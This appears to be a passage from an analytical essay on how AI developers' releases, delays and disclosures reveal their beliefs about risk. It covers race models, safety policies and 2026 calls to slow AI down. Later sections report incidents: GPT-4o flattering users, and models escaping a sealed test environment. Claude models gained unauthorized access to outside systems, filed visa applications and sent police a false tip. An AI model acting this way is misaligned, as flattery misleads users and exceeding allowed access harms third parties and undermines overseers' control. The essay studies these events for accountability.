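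Many executives would also expect to share in the benefits. Altman has predicted that advanced AI will bring "astounding triumphs", including fixing the climate and discovering all of physics, and Trout argues that the industry's leaders appear to believe what they say about the stakes. Someone with such hopes may accept a high personal risk for selfish reasons. An executive might expect to live another 35 years, think successful AI would double that to 70, and care only about living as long as possible. In the formula p < G/(G + D), the gain (G) and the loss (D) are then both 35 years, so going ahead makes sense for the executive at any risk of extinction below 50%. If the executive expected to gain only 3.5 years on average, the limit would still be about 9%.

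An executive who wants to live may still release a model they think could kill everyone if they expect great benefits from AI. One who hopes only for a larger bonus would have to believe the risk was far lower to release it.

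## How competition weakens the evidence

A company with competitors may release a product it fears because it expects much of the danger to exist even if it doesn't release the product. Competition with Airbus increased what Boeing could gain from the 737 MAX. Competition between AI developers also increases what each can gain from a release, but it can reduce the risk that each developer attributes to its own release as well.

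### The risk a company adds

Suppose an AI disaster would cost a developer $50 billion no matter who caused it, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. Trout lists this shared reputation among the things that distort developers' decisions. Suppose also that the developer would gain $1 billion by releasing a new model. If it has no rivals and thinks the release would create a 5% risk of disaster, the expected cost is $2.5 billion, so it holds the model back.

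Now suppose rivals' models already create a 4% risk, and the release would raise it to 5%. The developer faces an expected loss of $2 billion even if it doesn't release the model. Releasing it adds only $0.5 billion, so the developer goes ahead. In both cases its managers believe the world will face a 5% risk of disaster once the model is out.

Let p₀ be the probability of disaster if the company holds back and p₁ the probability if it releases. The bound on the managers' beliefs is then

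p₁ − p₀ < B/L.

With these figures, a release shows that the managers put the added risk, or *marginal risk*, below 2%. It doesn't show whether they put the total risk at 5% or 50%. Competition also raises B, the value of releasing compared with holding back. If falling behind would cost a developer $2 billion in lost customers, B rises to $3 billion, and a release shows only that the managers put the added risk below 6%.

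This reasoning works only if the company's model and its rivals' models create much the same danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger. But if managers fear that their own AI agents will escape their control, other companies' agents don't make that less likely. An independent 5% risk on top of the rivals' 4% would bring the total to 8.8%. The release would then add 4.8 percentage points, at an expected cost of $2.4 billion, and the company would not release the model. When a developer cites its rivals to justify a release, outsiders therefore need to know which danger it has in mind.

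A developer may also believe that releasing its model will make the world safer by drawing customers away from a more dangerous product. It would then release the model even if it expected to make no money and thought the technology as a whole was terrifying.

In the earlier example of 100 companies, 60% of those worried about their products released them anyway. If competition raised that to 90%, an observer who was 80% sure that a company was confident in its product would be only 81% sure after seeing it released.

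### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to finish first. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

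A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

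s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
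|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close, have more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a team that leads by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a team that leads by 1 takes every precaution.

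Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Every team in this model understands the danger. In the race with five teams, full enmity and no information, each team knows it has a 60% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and it enters anyway. An outsider would be badly wrong to take the winner's launch as a sign of confidence in its safety.

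The model exaggerates some of the pressure on real developers. It has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release new products every few months and sell them side by side. An executive who thought a disaster could kill everyone would also rarely think a rival's success was equally bad. With less enmity between competitors, the risk in the model falls but often doesn't disappear.

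Some experimental evidence also suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that put them at risk themselves. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found that participants' general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict who would choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game has far lower stakes than an AI company's decisions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring an executive's character or beliefs from a risky release made under pressure.

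### The most optimistic company releases first

Competition also affects which company releases a product first. When bidders at an auction can only estimate what something is worth, the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Trout thinks the frontier AI industry, with its many young companies funded by venture capital, is prone to the same problem.

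Suppose five developers are considering releasing the same kind of model, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. They test it separately and estimate the risk at 1%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%, so their average estimate is correct. If each is willing to release first only when it estimates the risk at below 2%, the company that estimated 1% will release first. Its managers sincerely believe the model is safe, but they release it only because they underestimated the risk.

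The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the danger badly enough to release. If each developer has an independent 20% chance of making this error, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one developer, 67% with five and 89% with ten. In practice, developers use similar tests and hire from one another, so they will often make the same mistakes. This weakens the winner's curse, but also makes agreement among them weaker evidence of safety.

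Once the optimist has released its model, the other four have less reason to hold back. If each of their releases would add only one percentage point to the risk, even the company that estimated 9% will go ahead. An outsider might take the five releases for five independent judgments that the technology is safe, when only one company thought it was.

A careful company could correct for the winner's curse. If its managers found that competitors were withholding similar models, they could treat that as evidence that they had missed something and raise their estimate of the danger. But they would first need to know that the competitors were waiting because of safety concerns.

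### What developers have written into policy

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

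Fortune reported that critics objected to this clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025. The conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they still let that developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be. The requirement to announce a change helps outsiders, who would otherwise have to guess whether OpenAI released a model because it was confident in it or because it was resigned to the competition. Even without an announcement, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

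Anthropic's change was larger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that, regardless of what anyone else did, the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, says the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate measures in place.

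Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also says that this situation had not yet arisen.

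Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave other reasons too. The company had found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The company might also need security that no single company could achieve alone, and the announcement cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". An executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

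In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. The revision also changed what outsiders can learn from a release. Under the old policy, if Anthropic released a model and was keeping its word, it must have judged the risk acceptable in absolute terms. Under the new one, it may have judged only that the model added little to a dangerous situation.

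In exchange, Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These reports are still statements by an interested party, but executives would find it harder to deceive the board, outside reviewers and the hundreds of employees who see the full text than to give a false answer in an interview.

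### "Others would do it anyway"

One objection to this reasoning is that it could be used to excuse any release. Suppose five developers each stand to gain $1 billion from releasing a model, and each model adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would cost every developer $50 billion. Whatever the other four do, each developer gains $1 billion by releasing and adds $0.5 billion to its own expected losses, so all five release. The total risk is then 5%, and each developer has an expected loss of $2.5 billion against a gain of $1 billion. All five would have been better off if none had released.

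Each developer in this example could truthfully say that holding back alone would have left it worse off and removed only a fifth of the danger. So all five can make this argument sincerely and still end up with a result none of them wants. The argument supports an agreement or law that binds all five at least as well as it supports any single release.

A release may also speed up rivals, whose behavior the argument treats as fixed. Competitors can study a new model, copy its features and use its success to raise money. If a release added one percentage point of risk directly and another two by bringing rivals' models forward, its expected cost to the developer would be $1.5 billion, and the developer should hold back even if it cared only about its own interests. Managers who want to release the model have a motive to overlook its effect on rivals.

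The excuse that rivals would have released a similar model anyway is hard to refute, because nobody can observe what they would have done if the company had waited. But outsiders can check whether a comparable model was already on sale, how its safeguards compared and how long competitors took to catch up. The excuse is weakest for a model that is well ahead of everything else, because releasing it creates a danger that no existing model poses.

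### The 2026 calls to slow down

If competition is pushing developers to release models they fear, they should want someone to restrain all of them at once. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for this on July 28, 2026, when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

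On September 12, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers had to slow its improvement so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported support from the heads of several of the largest companies within two days. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

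In November, Amodei proposed legislation in a second part of the essay. It would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had argued for relying on liability law instead of new regulation, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes, for its own benefit, the rules meant to restrain it.

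Sacks's charge could be true even if Amodei is sincere. Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, and a leading company might welcome a waiting period that preserved its lead. Amodei could know this and still be frightened of what the models will do, so his proposal is weak evidence for or against his sincerity.

The call, like Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, was a cheap signal if it had little chance of changing anything. If a company would lose $20 billion by slowing down and the call has a 2% chance of succeeding, the expected cost of making it is only $400 million.

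On September 18, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Musk's Grok models, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The legal risk gives even a sincere executive a reason not to negotiate a slowdown directly with rivals, so the lack of a deal doesn't show that their calls to slow down were insincere.

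Even with legal permission, each company would have to trust the others to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end profits for both. If each firm has little trust that the other is rational, both race until the disaster happens. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race until the disaster happens. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

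A firm also has little reason to stop if it can't quickly tell that its rival has stopped. But when news travels faster, each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped first. According to a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, more transparency can at first destroy an agreement to stop early at intermediate levels of trust, and restores it only when detection becomes fast enough. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that a slowdown would need ways to verify what companies report about their development. These claims about transparency are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because their teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped.

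### Why rivals distrust sincere warnings

A developer that finds evidence of danger could show it to competitors to persuade them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines why this might fail. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to fund an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab gains if its rival slows down, so the rival may suspect it of exaggerating the risk.

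Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous. It expects its competitor to issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real, and 50% of the time if it isn't, because a false warning might give the competitor an advantage. A warning should raise the lab's estimate only from 20% to 31%. If the lab expected a warning just 5% of the time when the danger isn't real, its estimate would rise to 82%. An honest competitor's warning would still raise the estimate only to 31% if the lab couldn't tell that the competitor was honest.

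In the model, labs that fear falling behind may set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling evidence doesn't move them. A lab can also destroy trust in everything it shares by disclosing only its most alarming evidence to strengthen a warning. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself.

A warning that rivals believe can also backfire. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a lab can warn about a dangerous capability only after it has verifiable evidence of it, so a competitor may learn from the warning how far the lab's research has come. If the competitive threat looks serious enough, the competitor will sometimes speed up, even though it accepts that the danger is real. A confidential channel for some warnings can sharply reduce this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025)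 concludes that even a limited disaster, which might serve as a warning to everyone, is unlikely to slow the race unless it changes what companies stand to gain, for example through new liability rules. Without such a change, the disaster could speed up the race if companies trust themselves more than their rivals.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* also describes a case in which a warning would be real evidence of a lab's concern. If a lab gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, it will issue one only when it expects the warning to reduce that risk overall. But AI companies can also gain attention, customers or favorable laws from their warnings, so outsiders can rarely assume that lower risk is the only benefit.

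A developer that fears its own models but is racing against rivals would probably warn people, find that its rivals didn't respond, and keep releasing models. A cynical developer that wanted to slow its competitors would behave the same way. Observers therefore can't tell the two apart from this behavior alone, although suspicious observers treat it as proof of bad faith.

### Tests that outsiders can apply

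A developer that blames its rivals for its releases should slow down when it is clearly ahead. Suppose a developer gains $1 billion by releasing a model now, but each month that a model this dangerous is available adds one percentage point to the risk of a $50 billion loss. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model in one month, releasing now adds one point, or $0.5 billion in expected losses, which is less than the gain. If the rival is six months behind, releasing now adds six points, or $3 billion, which is more than the gain. A developer that releases in the second case can't blame much of its decision on competition.

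If 70% of developers that sincerely blamed competition would slow down once they had a clear lead, and only 10% of those using it as a pretext would, then seeing a developer with a clear lead slow down should raise an observer's confidence in its sincerity from 50% to 88%. If the developer didn't slow down, that confidence should fall from 50% to 25%.

Anthropic has made a promise that fits this test. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has promised to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether these conditions were met, since the most capable models may exist only inside a company. For this reason, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*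 (2026), another model of AI competition, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

A company's promise to delay a release if it gains a lead is also easier to make than to keep. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem for governments. A country's promise not to abuse a powerful AI is credible only if the penalty for breaking it would be larger than the gain, and the people in charge may have changed by the time the country has such an AI. The same doubt applies to a company that has already replaced one safety commitment. An actual delay while the company was visibly ahead would be much better evidence than the promise.

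Outsiders can also see whether a developer accepts rules that bind it as well as its competitors. A developer would give good evidence of sincerity by backing a specific bill that let an independent body block its models, and by still backing the bill after lawmakers removed the parts that helped it against smaller rivals. If it praised such rules in public while its lobbyists worked for exemptions, outsiders should give more weight to the lobbying.

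A third test is whether a developer will make sacrifices so that rivals can check its restraint. Brundage argues that companies find it easier to be careful when they know that others are too, and suggests neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without revealing all the evidence behind it. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, and points out that inspectors already visit chemical factories without giving away trade secrets. A developer that was racing only because it distrusted its competitors would have a strong interest in such arrangements, even if it had to let outsiders into its own labs first.

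## What AI developers have released, held back and disclosed

Outsiders can now compare what AI developers knew with what they did for a few decisions, though most of the public information comes from the companies themselves. These decisions include a release that OpenAI regretted, OpenAI's and Anthropic's choices to hold back models for a time, and their disclosures in 2026 that models had done unauthorized things on the real internet.

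### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

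OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who had been given the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process included no test for it. Managers considered holding the update back because of the staff's concerns alone, but decided to launch it.

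OpenAI has since said this was the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers. User trials were especially unsuited to finding this flaw, because people often like being agreed with. If users approved of 80% of good updates and 90% of sycophantic ones, their approval would be slight evidence that an update was sycophantic. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse.

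This account suggests that the managers sincerely thought the update was good. They had a vague warning that something was wrong, and encouraging figures that gave them a reason to discount it. They may have engaged in motivated reasoning, as Merck's managers perhaps did, or just trusted the wrong tests. We can't tell which from this account, because OpenAI wrote it itself, a week after the launch. But OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers is fairly credible, because it makes the company look worse.

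OpenAI could also undo the release, and doing so took about 24 hours. When a company can withdraw a product, the loss L in the bound p < B/L includes only the harm done before the withdrawal. Suppose a flawed update would cost a company $10 million a day, and a good one would earn it $4 million. If the company expects to notice a flaw and withdraw the update within four days, it expects to lose at most $40 million, so a release shows only that its managers put the risk of a flaw below 10%. If the flawed update would stay in use for a year, a release would show that they put the risk below about 0.1%. Releasing software that is easy to withdraw is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than selling a car. But withdrawing a product doesn't help the people it has already harmed. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had a seriously harmful conversation that weekend, that would be 50,000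 people.

Withdrawing the update was fairly easy for OpenAI, since users were complaining and the previous version was ready to replace it. The promises it made afterward could be harder to keep. It said it would block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the quantitative results looked good. If it keeps this promise, its later releases will be better evidence that its staff have no serious doubts.

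### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he took his own life that April. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model in May 2024, before Google presented its new products. Seven more lawsuits, filed in November 2025, also allege that OpenAI cut the testing to a week.

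The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to finish their tests within a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death, and argued in a November 2025 court filing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Google and another chatbot developer, Character.AI, agreed in January 2026 to settle similar cases brought by other families. Like Merck's settlement, these settlements are weak evidence of what the developers believed.

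If the plaintiffs are right that GPT-4o's safety testing was cut from months to a week, its release is weaker evidence that the model was safe. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious flaw, and months of testing would catch 90% of these flaws while a week would catch 30%. A model that passed the long tests would have about a 1% chance of being flawed, and one that passed the short tests about a 7% chance. Managers who understood this could not reasonably be as confident after a week as after several months. The shortening alone doesn't show whether they expected the tests to find nothing or intended to launch whatever the tests found.

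Adam Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it could not have contributed to his death. OpenAI's account of its mistakes in April 2025 is therefore not an admission about the version he used.

### GPT-2 and the first version of Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold back a language model. It announced GPT-2, a program that could write several convincing paragraphs in response to a prompt, but published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

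OpenAI gave up little revenue by waiting, because GPT-2 was a research project that it would otherwise have given away. The delay annoyed other researchers, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the announcement did attract a lot of attention. But OpenAI's later actions make caution the more likely explanation. It released the model in stages and worked with outside researchers who studied possible misuse in the meantime. By August, however, two recent graduates had built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding the original any longer would have prevented little harm, so its release in November shows only that OpenAI thought releasing it would add little risk.

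Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release one until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a 2023 CSET report on costly signals, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner illustrated Quek's four types of signal with examples from AI. They classed keeping account of the chips in data centers as an installment cost, and investing in models that are easier to interpret as a reducible cost. They counted Claude's delay as an installment cost too, because Anthropic accepted a continuing loss of revenue that it could not recover. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

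Publicity is an unlikely motive for the delay, because few outsiders knew about it at the time. But Anthropic was a small startup that might have struggled to serve a popular chatbot. Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic's managers probably expected to give up much less than ChatGPT's later success would suggest. Their decision is evidence only that they were willing to accept the loss they expected then.

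Anthropic said it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. That reason rests on a belief about how rivals would react, which Anthropic could have held while thinking Claude perfectly safe for its users. Its later conduct fits this explanation, since it released Claude after ChatGPT was on the market, when a release would do less to speed up the race.

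The report caused a dispute at OpenAI because Toner sat on its board. It contrasted Anthropic's restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had appeared to spur at other companies. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner about the report, and had told colleagues that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. US regulators were investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the report as academic analysis. The board dismissed Altman that month, but he returned within days and Toner left. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so the episode is poor evidence of what OpenAI's directors thought of its models. But it suggests that Altman thought outsiders' judgments of OpenAI's conduct could harm the company. That concern gives developers a reason to show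 restraint publicly even if they don't believe their models are dangerous.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had far more to lose by 2026, when it restricted access to its Mythos models because of their hacking abilities. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 blog essay, reports that Anthropic began using the first version internally on February 24 and had not released it to the public four months later. Selected partners could use it through a program called Project Glasswing. By late August, Anthropic was selling a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with filters that block prohibited hacking requests. Partners could use Claude Mythos 5 without those filters.

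Anthropic lost some sales by waiting and also spent money on security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company also reassigned some researchers and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. If each engineer costs $1 million a year and the work took three months, their time cost about $38 million. That is small for a company that might be worth $2 trillion, but the delayed features and the unsold model probably cost much more.

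Critics suspect that Anthropic's caution is partly marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She thinks it has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm its models can do now. According to the article, people have used Claude to commit fraud and create malware. Restricting Mythos did advertise the model's power, though limited computing capacity could also explain part of the delay.

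The security work is harder to explain as publicity, since Anthropic could have drawn attention with an announcement alone, without moving 150 engineers off products. The work is good evidence that Anthropic's managers believed Mythos was powerful, but weaker evidence that they were concerned for the public, because Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect a model it thought well-resourced attackers might try to steal.

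Governments, as well as companies, delayed releases in 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Government-ordered delays show outsiders what officials fear but nothing about what the developer believes. Companies' voluntary restraint was also limited. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping.

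### Models in use before release

Anthropic used Mythos internally for months before releasing it, so the release date is a poor guide to when Anthropic thought the model was safe to use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains why this matters. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release makes sense for cars, because most of the danger comes from driving them, but it is too late to prevent these harms from an AI model.

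Comparing how a company treats a model internally and externally can indicate which risks its managers fear. If Anthropic's managers mainly feared that criminals would misuse Mythos, they had good reason to keep it from the public and use it themselves. That policy made less sense if they mainly feared that the model would escape their control, because it could escape from inside the company. The restriction is therefore evidence that they worried about misuse, and the internal use is some evidence that they thought they could control the model. The evidence about control is weak because a model that speeds up research is so valuable to its developer. If internal use is worth $5 billion and an escape would cost the company $50 billion, using the model shows only that managers put the risk of an escape below 10%.

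*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release of an AI may increase the danger. On this view, the most important moment comes when a company lets an AI do its research, because that AI will shape the goals of its successors. By the time the company releases a successor powerful enough to take over, it may be too late to intervene. During the delay, the public and outside researchers know only the weaker models and have less chance to prepare. The essay recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

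The essay also considers reasons to delay release. Keeping a model private gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before criminals can exploit them, and stops rivals from using the model in their own research. The essay tentatively concludes that the benefits of release probably outweigh these concerns. If the argument is right, a company that relies on a model internally while withholding it from the public is less cautious than it appears.

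### Reports of models' unauthorized actions

The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests and internal use, so a record of public releases would not include them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. On July 30, it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

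The search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August, when it was assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR and noticed that it had overlooked a set with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Its first report was therefore incomplete, even though it had apparently tried to find every case.

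On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published another incident. It had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic could not have kept this secret, because AISI had the evidence and could publish it.

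On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, and said it had notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). This probably made some tests slower and less realistic, but cost Anthropic no sales.

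Outside sources supplied details that Anthropic's report left out. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said a model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia's police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic said it had left out the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sound, but leaving out the names also made the incidents seem less alarming.

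The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued its warning to developers the same day. The task force called compliance "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not specify penalties. The warning was its first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A week later, the task force had started work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Eastland reports that President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

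### Is disclosure better evidence than release?

A company that reports its own failures usually gets bad publicity and closer attention from regulators, so a secretive company has more reason to keep quiet than a candid one. But secretive companies sometimes disclose failures too, because a government agency could find a model's visits in its own records, or an employee could talk, and the company would then look as if it had covered up the incident.

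Suppose there are 100 developers, half candid and half secretive, and 40% of each group have a serious incident. If 80% of the candid ones report it and 30% of the secretive ones do, 16 reports will come from candid developers and six from secretive ones. A report should therefore raise an observer's estimate that a developer is candid from 50% to 73%. In the earlier example, a release raised the estimate that a company believed its product safe from 50% to only 61%. On these figures, disclosure is better evidence of candor than release is of a belief in safety. This would no longer be true if the secretive developers expected to be caught, because nearly all of them would then report too.

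In its August account, Anthropic disclosed information that nobody outside the company was likely to discover. It wrote that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach them to hide what they are thinking. It had also found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, and staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about them as false alarms. Anthropic had an interest in looking thorough, but these admissions are still better evidence of candor than its reports of activity that the affected websites could have noticed themselves.

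Disclosing a model's flaws does not show that the model is safe. Anthropic believes that two failings in its models contributed to the July incidents. The models may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the reports it publishes with new models. Its managers therefore knew of these flaws when they released models and sent them to testers, and they relied mostly on the setup of the test environment to prevent harm.

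A developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. Someone who judged developers by how many incidents they reported might rate a company that searched 481 million transcripts worse than one that searched none. Zuckerberg made this complaint about Meta's research on teenagers, and the problem gives AI developers the same reason to stop looking for incidents.

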